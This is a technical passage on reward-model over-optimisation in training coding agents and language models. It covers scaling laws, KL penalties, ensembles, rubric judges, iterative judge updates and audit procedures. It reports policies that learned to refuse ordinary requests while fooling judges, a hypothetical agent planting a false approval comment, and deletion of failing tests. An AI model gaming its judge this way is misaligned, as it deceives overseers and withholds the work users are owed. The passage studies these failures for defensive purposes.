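Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the *gold judge*, as a stand-in for the true standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold judge.

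They measured how far each policy had moved with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = E[ log ( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) ]

Here π₀ is the policy before training, and the average is over outputs of the trained policy. KL is the average of the quantity *r* that KTO calculates for each attempt. If training hasn't changed the policy, KL is 0. If the policy has dropped half of its outputs and made the others twice as likely, KL is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-*n*, the researchers calculated KL as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

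With *d* as the square root of KL, the gain in the gold judge's score closely followed two formulas:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* sets how quickly quality rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the gain is lost. The table gives values of the best-of-*n* formula for *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| *d* | KL | Attempts per task (*n*) | Gain in quality |
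|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at *d* = 2 and falls to zero by *d* = 4. A developer who keeps the best of a few dozen attempts would stop well before the peak in this example. Halving *β* would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the loss grows more slowly with distance. With the same constants, the gain would peak at *d* ≈ 20 and fall to zero at *d* ≈ 55. But the real constants differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

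The best-of-*n* formula, chosen from results up to *n* = 1,000, also predicted later results up to *n* = 60,000. The gain faded more slowly with larger reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. All of these experiments used single answers rather than agents' work. They also measured only the gap between a reward model and the gold judge, so a maintainer's own mistakes would add to that gap.

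A developer can't avoid this curve just by leaving out the separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy can move away from them as easily as from a judge's training data. Cursor, by contrast, keeps its data close to on-policy.

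More comparisons allow a larger gain, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for the case where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* and the developer collects all *M* comparisons in advance:

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The constant *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given task. If *p* is 0.01, the limit is about 2.5*σ* with 1,000 comparisons and 3.9*σ* with 100,000, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by less than 60%. With 100,000 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a KL of about 7.6 can't raise the limit, but it still takes the policy further from the data the judge learned from.

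Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gain depends on *M*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain closely followed the square root of log *M*, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. With the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and their gold judge was again a model.

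### Judges with similar agreement and different results

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this prevents over-optimisation. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then used these judges to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the resulting models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

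The judges that reasoned normally learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. For comparison, the researchers trained other judges with reinforcement learning on the scores alone. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge. The statistic corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's score as training continued |
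|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 85.1 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Fell after an early rise |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of the gold scores of the policies it trained. The 4B judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it less than the 14B judge without reasoning did, but led to far higher gold scores. Its agreement was also less than one point higher than that of the 4B judge trained on scores alone, yet the gold scores of their policies moved in opposite directions. Training scores didn't reveal the difference either, because almost all the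 policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that trained them. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones let gold scores peak higher and fall later, but none prevented the fall.

Reasoning didn't always keep gold scores from falling. They also fell with the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than with the 1.7B judge that didn't reason. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens before each score led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and the best results came from one that wrote nearly 1,000.

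Agreement can also mislead because it doesn't measure how widely a judge spreads its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models are not necessarily better teachers, and that policies tended to improve more when the scores of their initial attempts varied more. A judge could rank eight attempts perfectly but give them all scores between 0.50 and 0.51, which would make the policy gradient very small.

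When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the highest gold scores, they found that the policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that made the refusal look correct. They saw the same strategy throughout more than 100 answers they inspected from one policy. The gold judge still gave the answers high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn it about this pattern. These findings weaken the earlier evidence that a developer should use a judge that reasons at length and has learned from a stronger one.

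The policy built from a Llama model with eight billion parameters also deceived a second judge, GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical requests. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar strategy and scored 86.2% on the technical requests, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The policies built from the two Qwen models didn't score as high on this benchmark.

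The study had no human raters, but refusing to write an essay clearly fails a request for one. It is less clear why the reasoning judges led to this result. They had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have learned its weaknesses too. If so, a policy that found such a weakness in the small judge would also have found it in the larger gold judge, and the rising gold score would be a result of reward hacking, not evidence against it. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have.

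A high score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove quality, even if a second judge agrees. A developer comparing these policies by their gold scores would have chosen the one that refused to do the work. A coding agent might do the equivalent by submitting a pull request that changes nothing and arguing persuasively that the reported bug is intended behaviour. The maintainer would notice this after reading a few of these pull requests, but only if somebody sends them the agent's highest-scoring work.

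### Why a low average error is not enough

Training against a judge can make an agent worse even if the judge is almost perfectly accurate on the agent's current work. Suppose half of the agent's attempts at a bug are good, with a true value of 0.9, and the rest are worthless, with a value of 0. The judge scores all of them correctly except one in 1,000, a worthless attempt with a comment claiming that the maintainer has already approved the change. The judge gives that attempt a score of 1, so the judge's average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises the judge's score will produce only worthless changes with this comment, and the average true value will fall from 0.45 to 0.

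The judge's average error hides the problem because it weights each mistake by how often the untrained agent triggers it, and training changes those frequencies. In the example, the false comment becomes 1,000 times as common. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) expresses this as an upper limit on the damage, equal to the judge's error on its own training data multiplied by a factor that grows as the agent's outputs move away from those data.

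*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a similar result for best-of-*n*. It constructs cases in which the judge's average error is small, but a large enough *n* makes best-of-*n* choose the worst answer from a group where picking at random would have done better. No average accuracy short of perfect is therefore enough to rule out this failure, unless the developer also limits how far the policy can move or knows something about where the errors are. The constructed cases are worst cases, so they don't show how often real judges fail in this way.

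### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

The usual way to limit the policy's movement is to subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that training maximises

average score − *λ* × KL

The best possible policy under this objective makes each attempt more or less likely according to its score:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(score/*λ*)

The larger *λ* is, the closer the policy stays to where it started and the less it follows the judge. The table applies this formula to the agent with the false comment.

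| *λ* | Attempts with the false comment | Judge's average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 23% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With the right penalty, the agent gets almost all of the possible benefit from this flawed judge, but with a penalty one tenth as large it loses nearly everything while the judge's score keeps rising. The developer therefore can't use the judge's scores to choose the penalty, and needs some verdicts from the maintainer or tests that don't involve the judge.

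Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show why the change is so abrupt. The loss from using an imperfect judge depends on *e*^(error/*λ*), so it can grow exponentially as the error increases or the penalty *λ* shrinks. They also prove that a small average error limits the loss, but for scores between 0 and 1 the limit includes a factor that can be as large as *e*^(2/*λ*)/*λ*. That is about 7 when *λ* is 1 and about five billion when *λ* is 0.1. This is only an upper limit, and the agent in the example does very well at 0.1, but a guarantee that loose is useless in practice.

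KL penalties have helped less in experiments than the table might suggest. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping the training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the quality was no better than without a penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their 14B judge, and the policy learned to exploit the judge at every weight.

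Whether a penalty can work depends partly on how large the rare errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and not heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty leads to better and better work. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score at almost no KL. Suppose one attempt in a million triggers an error of 1,000 points. Raising the rate to one attempt in 1,000 adds about 1 point to the average score at a KL of 0.006, and 99.9% of the agent's work can stay unchanged.

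The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have heavy tails. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and gained less than 0.03 points. A developer can also rule out this failure by capping the scores, and a judge that outputs the probability of a merge caps them automatically. Capping doesn't protect against errors like the false comment, because the scores in that case never exceeded 1.

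Another option is to penalise outputs more heavily if they were rare before training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for using the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of π²/π₀ over all outputs, minus 1. In the example, a policy that always produces good work has a KL of 0.69, and one that always adds the false comment has a KL of 6.9. Their chi-squared divergences are 1 and 999. The paper proves that this divergence limits how much accuracy the judge can lose as the policy moves. However, it would penalise a rare but excellent solution just as heavily.

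Penalizing an agent for acting differently from its starting policy has a further problem, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. If a coding agent deletes a failing test at turn 3 and then works exactly as it would have in a project without that test, the penalty reflects only one unusual command in 64 turns. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a family of these penalties, including KL and chi-squared, can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, even if the judge's scores correlate well with true reward under the starting policy. In some tasks, a policy can score better than the starting policy after the penalty is subtracted and still earn less true reward.

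### Using several judges

A developer can also train several judges (an *ensemble*) and average their scores, which reduces the errors that the judges make independently. Suppose each judge's error has the same variance as quality, as in the first example, but half of that variance comes from mistakes they all share. With one judge, 50% of a selected gain is real. With four judges, 62% is real, and with any number of judges the share can't exceed 67%.

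Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL-penalised training. As the number of judges grows, the policy approaches the one that training on their average judgment would produce. This is the same policy that a perfect judge would produce if the judges are right on average, but the policy learns any bias they share.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data and found that they reduced reward hacking but failed to prevent several real cases of it. Judges built from the same pretrained model are especially likely to share errors, but combining different models may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models together evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved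 at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one evaluator. The policy had apparently learned to write solutions that all the evaluators overrated.

An ensemble is therefore more useful against noise than against a persuasive agent. The developer can still use disagreement among the judges to choose which attempts to send to the maintainer. But if the maintainer sees only those attempts, nobody will notice a mistake that all the judges share.

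### Training against rubrics

A rubric seems harder to exploit than a single score because each of its criteria is specific. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model against rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b (Liu and colleagues' gold judge) as a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

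With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied. On medical questions, the three panel models unanimously rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that included only one of two required items, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

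The researchers also found a way to detect when the policy has stopped improving without using another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

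Even the strong judge couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

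A rubric for code could have the same imbalance. If a pull request scores separate points for tests, comments, documentation, error handling and an explanation, the agent can raise its score by adding all five to every change. It would lose no points for rewriting half of the project unless the rubric also had a criterion for limiting the change to the bug. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria about what to avoid, but they didn't test whether this works.

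The evidence that quality fell also depends on automated judges. On individual criteria, the panel's models matched medical and scientific experts about as well as experts match each other in similar work. But no experts compared the trained model's answers with the original's, and the panel may rate long answers lower than a doctor would. Physicians could check this with 100 blind comparisons. If they preferred the original answers about as often as the panel did, the margin of error would be roughly 8 percentage points, small enough to confirm that training had made the answers worse.

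## Updating the judge with fresh verdicts during training

If the agent learns to exploit its judge during training, for instance by adding 300 nearly identical tests to every fix, the maintainer can review some of these changes and explain what is wrong with them. The developer can then correct the judge and continue training.

### The procedure

1. The maintainer reviews a first batch of the agent's attempts, scores each one and writes down the reasons. The developer builds a judge from these reviews.
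2. The developer trains the agent against the judge for a limited number of steps.
3. The updated agent attempts a random sample of tasks.
4. The maintainer scores these attempts, again with reasons, without seeing the judge's scores.
5. The developer compares the maintainer's average score with the one from the last check, and compares the maintainer's and the judge's scores attempt by attempt.
6. If the maintainer's average is still rising and the two sets of scores still agree, training continues with the same judge. Otherwise, the developer updates the judge with the new reviews first.
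7. When further updates no longer raise the maintainer's average, the developer stops and keeps the version of the agent that the maintainer scored highest.

The judge's average can't replace the maintainer's in step 5, because it usually rises whether or not the work is improving. The check also needs enough reviews. If the maintainer accepts about half the work and refuses the rest, the difference in acceptance rate between two checks of 100 reviews each has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so a fall of five points per round could go unnoticed for several rounds.

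### Both routes on the same tasks

Ye and Benton compared this procedure with direct training on two writing tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, learned to write 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. The judge started as a copy of the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert.

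Direct training produced gains of 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. When the researchers continued past that point, the outputs collapsed into repetitive patterns, so they chose by hand where to stop. They counted the gains at that point as 100% and measured every other method against them.

| Method | Stories: share of gain | Plans: share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores used directly | 100% | 100% |
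| Judge with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Better instructions for the writer, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Judge with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer verdicts | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, smallest budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned judge, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

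The rubric method used about 3,000 verdicts on the stories. Ye and Benton say only that direct training used on the order of 100,000, but "50 times fewer" implies about 150,000.

Using a judge saves the expert time because the expert scores far fewer stories. Each training step on the stories used eight attempts at each of eight topics, so direct training needed 64 expert verdicts per step. At ten minutes per verdict, one person would need more than ten hours for each step. With the smallest budget for a fine-tuned judge, the judge scored about 32,000 stories between updates while the expert reviewed 1,500, or about one for every 21 the judge scored.

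### Updating the judge's instructions

Rewriting a judge's instructions is the least resource-intensive way to update it. Ye and Benton gave the expert model ten of its own critiques alongside the judge's, and had it write a rubric that would bring the judge's scores closer to the expert's. They generated 20 rubrics for the stories this way and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. Most of the expert's judgments went to measurement, because writing a rubric took only ten critiques, while choosing among the 20 took up to 800 verdicts and checking the policy took another 100 every 50 steps.

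Nearly all of the improvement came while the first two versions of the rubric were in use. In later rounds, the judge soon gave almost every story close to the highest score, and new rubrics generally didn't restore the agreement it had at the start. For the plans, updating the rubric did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Haiku was already a fairly good judge with the expert's instructions, so there may have been less for a rubric to improve.

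Showing the judge complete examples of the expert's grading worked worse than giving it rubrics. With some sets of examples, the judge agreed well with the expert at first, but the policy learned to exploit it sooner. Giving the judge separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gain with around 5,000 verdicts, but this failed on the plans.

In Ye and Benton's tests, sending the expert only the most difficult attempts, which a developer might expect to save verdicts, produced no better judges than sending a random sample. They tried choosing the attempts on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. A random sample also shows how good the agent's work is on average, which a sample of difficult attempts can't.

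### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and repeated this with new work at fixed intervals.

| Task and budget | First batch of verdicts | Verdicts per update | Steps between updates | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
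| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

On the stories, the light budget was three times as large as the ultra-light one but recovered about the same share. Both fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. The researchers kept the same training settings to make the comparison fair, and they think better settings might have prevented the instability.

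The first batch of verdicts has to be large because fine-tuning on a small one makes the judge worse. On the stories, the judge's agreement with the expert fell below its starting level after a small number of examples, and rose well above it only with more examples and repeated passes through them. A developer with 300 verdicts could therefore fine-tune on all of them and end up with a worse judge than the original model. Testing the judge on verdicts kept out of its training would reveal this before it did any harm.

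### Continuing or starting again

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, even with a better judge, so they also restarted training from the original story model with the judge from each round. The judges from the second and third rounds could produce the full gain, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the original model's stories, couldn't. All three agreed about equally well with the expert on stories like the original model's, and the later judges did better only after several hundred steps of training. The fresh verdicts had taught them about kinds of stories that the original model didn't write.

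*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting from the original model in each of four rounds with continuing from the previous round's policy. In each round, a reward model with seven billion parameters compared answers to 1,000 instructions in place of people. The policies and judges were far smaller. Restarting gave the most reliable results. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better judge. Restarting uses more computing time, but the maintainer's earlier reviews remain useful.

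Wolf and colleagues also found that training the judge on verdicts from all rounds worked better than using only the latest verdicts, mostly because it gave the judge more data. When they kept the amount of data constant by sampling from every round, the result was only slightly better than with the latest round alone. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

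### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story judge to predict only the expert's scores, using the same number of verdicts as in the heavy budget. The policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round. Each update sharply improved the judge's agreement with the expert, but agreement soon fell again. The judge trained on the full critiques lasted much longer with the same amount of data.

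A likely reason is that a bare score doesn't show what was wrong. If the weak stories in the first batch happen to be short, a judge that rewards length will predict the scores fairly well until the policy starts writing long, bad stories. A critique that mentions a muddled ending makes this mistake less likely.

One judge also wrote a critique before each score, while the other gave a score immediately, so Ye and Benton's comparison can't separate the effect of writing critiques from the effect of learning from them. But Liu and colleagues used scores alone to teach judges to reason, and those judges still led to over-optimisation. This suggests that writing out reasons isn't enough if nobody has taught the judge which reasons are right.

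*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found something similar in creative writing. Judges that had learned to reason from preference labels alone agreed with a larger gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared the immediate judges' preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate judge's policy in only 42.

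The maintainer may not need to give scores. In another experiment, Ye and Benton showed the judge a story and the expert's critique, but not the expert's score, and had it write its own critique and score. They discarded outputs that mentioned the expert's critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining outputs without seeing that critique. This worked as well as training on both the expert's critiques and scores, and recovered about 80% of the gain with the ultra-light budget. A maintainer who finds it hard to choose between a 4 and a 5 could leave out the score and spend the time on the explanation.

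*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from critiques by real people. It found that judges often choose the right answer for poor reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 34% of the time. The researchers then trained one judge on people's choices and a second on both those choices and the main points of people's critiques, and used each judge to train a policy for 100 steps. Four other models compared the two policies' answers. They preferred the second judge's policy in 52% of comparisons and the first judge's in 39%, and called the rest ties. The training was too short to show whether critiques from people make a judge last as long as the expert model's critiques did.

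Training a judge to give better reasons has also had limited success so far. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that adding a reward for matching people's reasons raised a judge's consistency with those reasons from 25% to 37%, so most of the reasons still didn't match.

### Predicting whether a judge will help

Before spending days on training, a developer wants to know whether a judge will improve the agent. Ye and Benton used *advantage correlation* to predict this. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of all attempts at the same task. The correlation is high when the expert and the judge tend to score the same attempts above average, even if one gives higher scores overall.

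A short derivation shows why this should matter. Let *A*_J be the judge's advantage for attempt *y* at task *x*, and *R*_E the expert's score. A small amount of training against the judge changes the probability of each attempt by roughly

*η* π(*y* | *x*) *A*_J(*x*, *y*)

where *η* sets the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up the results gives the change in the expert's average score:

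change ≈ *η* E[*R*_E *A*_J] = *η* E[*A*_E *A*_J]

The expert's score can become the expert's advantage *A*_E because the judge's advantages for each task average to zero, so subtracting a constant from the expert's scores makes no difference. Dividing by the standard deviations *σ*_E and *σ*_J of the two sets of advantages, and averaging over tasks, gives the correlation:

*ρ* = E_*x*[ E[*A*_E *A*_J | *x*] / (*σ*_E *σ*_J) ]

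Suppose the maintainer scores four attempts at the date bug 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the judge scores them 70, 80, 50 and 40. The maintainer's advantages are 30, 10, −10 and −30, and the judge's are 10, 20, −10 and −20. The average product of the paired advantages is 300, and their correlation is 0.85. The judge put the two best attempts in the wrong order, but a small training step on its scores should still help.

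A positive correlation didn't always lead to improvement. Ye and Benton's estimates were nearly always too high, and usually predicted a rise even when the expert's scores were falling. At one point they correctly predicted a fall, but the actual fall was much larger.

The derivation assumes that training changes each attempt's probability separately and only slightly. A real update changes the model's weights, which also affects attempts that nobody has scored. After many updates, the policy produces attempts that were not in the sample. Ye and Benton suggest another cause, which is that scores can fall much faster than they rise. A story can become incoherent or far too long in a few steps, and the expert's score collapses.

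The correlation is also a poor way to detect rare faults, such as the false comment that appeared in one attempt in 1,000. A sample of 800 would contain no examples of it 45% of the time, and a single example would hardly affect the correlation.

Agreement on a fixed set of examples has the same weakness. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points during its training. The version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar results on standard benchmarks. The policy trained with one improved steadily, while the performance of the policy trained with the other collapsed, even though the reward rose in both cases.

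Advantage correlation is still useful for choosing among similar judges, because among rubrics produced in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually led to larger gains. It is less useful for comparing different kinds of judge, since example-based instructions could score well and then fail quickly. Measuring it precisely takes about 1,000 verdicts, or almost 170 hours of a maintainer's time at ten minutes each. A falling correlation during training is a reason to check the agent's work, but only the maintainer's scores on that work show whether the work has got worse.

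### How far the results apply to a maintainer

Ye and Benton note that they studied only two tasks and two pairs of models, and ran each method only once or twice. Runs with the same data but different random seeds varied noticeably, so small differences, such as 35% versus 39% for the plans, mean little. The differences between fine-tuned judges and rubrics are much larger.

A model is also an unusually convenient expert. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points, and it explained every score without fatigue. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, often refused changes that their own projects had merged. A judge would probably need more verdicts from a less consistent expert, and it would learn less from a one-line comment than from a detailed critique.

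The expert model, Opus, both supplied the verdicts used to train the judges and measured the results, so fresh verdicts could correct the judges' mistakes but not Opus's. If a policy had learned to write bad stories that Opus rated highly, its score would have counted as a gain. The same kind of failure occurred in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where policies that refused to do the task earned high scores from the gold judge.

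Neither task involved an agent. The expert had to read only a 1,000-word text, and ten minutes may not be enough to give a useful verdict on 64 turns of an agent's work.

### What each route costs

The table applies Ye and Benton's savings to a maintainer who needs ten minutes per verdict, assuming that direct training takes 100,000 verdicts. If it takes 150,000, every figure is 50% larger.

| Route | Verdicts | Hours | Share of gain in the experiments |
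|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 100,000 | 16,700 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned judge, 3 times fewer | 33,000 | 5,600 | 100% for the stories |
| Fine-tuned judge, 10 times fewer | 10,000 | 1,700 | 100% for the plans |
| Fine-tuned judge, 20 times fewer | 5,000 | 830 | About 80% for the stories |
| Judge with updated rubrics, 50 times fewer | 2,000 | 330 | Up to 35% for the stories |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the fine-tuned judge that needs the fewest hours would take one person about five months. For the stories, the last 20% of the gain was about 8 points and would take about 4,700 more hours.

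These figures leave out the time it takes to explain each verdict. If each explanation adds five minutes, 5,000 verdicts take 1,250 hours, which is still far less than direct training. But if a judge needs a third as many verdicts as direct training, 20-minute explanations cancel the saving.

The maintainer may not have to explain every verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. A second model learned from the critiques which points a good assessment should cover, then checked the judge's reasoning, including on comparisons without critiques. The resulting judges did better than competing ones on seven benchmarks, although benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a good policy. Wang and colleagues found that it matters how the data are combined. When they rewarded a judge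 for matching critiques where they existed and used only the preferences elsewhere, it did worse than a judge trained on preferences alone.

Training directly on human verdicts makes sense when people produce them in the course of their work, as users of Cursor's Tab do, and the verdicts are a good enough guide to quality. In that case, a judge would add errors and save hardly any time. A large company could also pay for direct verdicts on a narrow, valuable task. Twenty reviewers could give 100,000 verdicts in about five months, but training would have to wait for their verdicts after every step.

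An updated judge is the better choice when each verdict takes minutes and the developer can obtain several thousand verdicts with reasons. The reviewers have to be available throughout training, because verdicts collected in advance can't cover what the agent learns later. An update with 1,500 verdicts takes 250 hours of review, so with five full-time reviewers, each update would delay training by a little over a week.

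Many projects don't have enough reviewer time for either. At ten reviews a day, one maintainer would need 500 days to give 5,000 verdicts. If the same maintainer can spare only 50 hours, the developer has 300 verdicts, too few to fine-tune a judge safely. The developer could put ten in a rubric, use 100 for each of two checks, and stop training at the first clear fall in the maintainer's scores. Based on Ye and Benton's results, this might recover a third of the possible gain or much less. The developer could instead use most of the 300 for KTO or for fine-tuning on accepted work, which Ye and Benton didn't test, and keep the rest to check whether the agent had improved.

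## Checking whether the agent has learned the standard

Suppose training is over and an auditor has to decide whether the coding agent can start submitting pull requests to the project. The judge's scores have gone up, and the maintainer accepts more of the agent's work than before. Both would also happen if the agent had learned only what the maintainer will accept. More of the maintainer's ordinary verdicts can't rule this out, so the auditor also needs a slower, more thorough review of the same work.

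### Three measurements of the same work

The auditor compares *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent that the developer saved at different points in training.

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what counts as a failure and how many failures would stop the release.
2. The auditor picks 100 bugs at random from the kind of work the agent will do, leaving out any that the agent or the judge saw in training.
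3. Four checkpoints, including the agent from before training, each attempt all 100 bugs. An attempt that ends without a change counts as a failure, unless the agent had a good reason to stop.
4. One version of the judge scores all 400 attempts.
5. The maintainer reviews the attempts as usual, in about ten minutes each. They arrive in random order with nothing to identify the checkpoint, mixed with some work of known quality.
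6. An expert who hasn't seen the scores or the verdicts spends an hour on each attempt. The expert reads the log, runs the program, writes new tests and names any requirement that the change fails.
7. The auditor compares how much each measurement changed between checkpoints.

If the maintainer becomes more lenient over time, the random order keeps that from looking like an improvement in the agent. Using one version of the judge avoids a similar problem, since an updated judge may score the same work differently. If the developer trained the agent directly on verdicts, there is no judge to check and the auditor can skip step 4.

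The verdicts in step 5 should be new, because a project's existing records may contain few human judgments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

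| Checkpoint | Judge accepts | Maintainer accepts | Expert passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 44% | 35% |
| Early | 65% | 62% | 52% |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Final | 97% | 79% | 41% |

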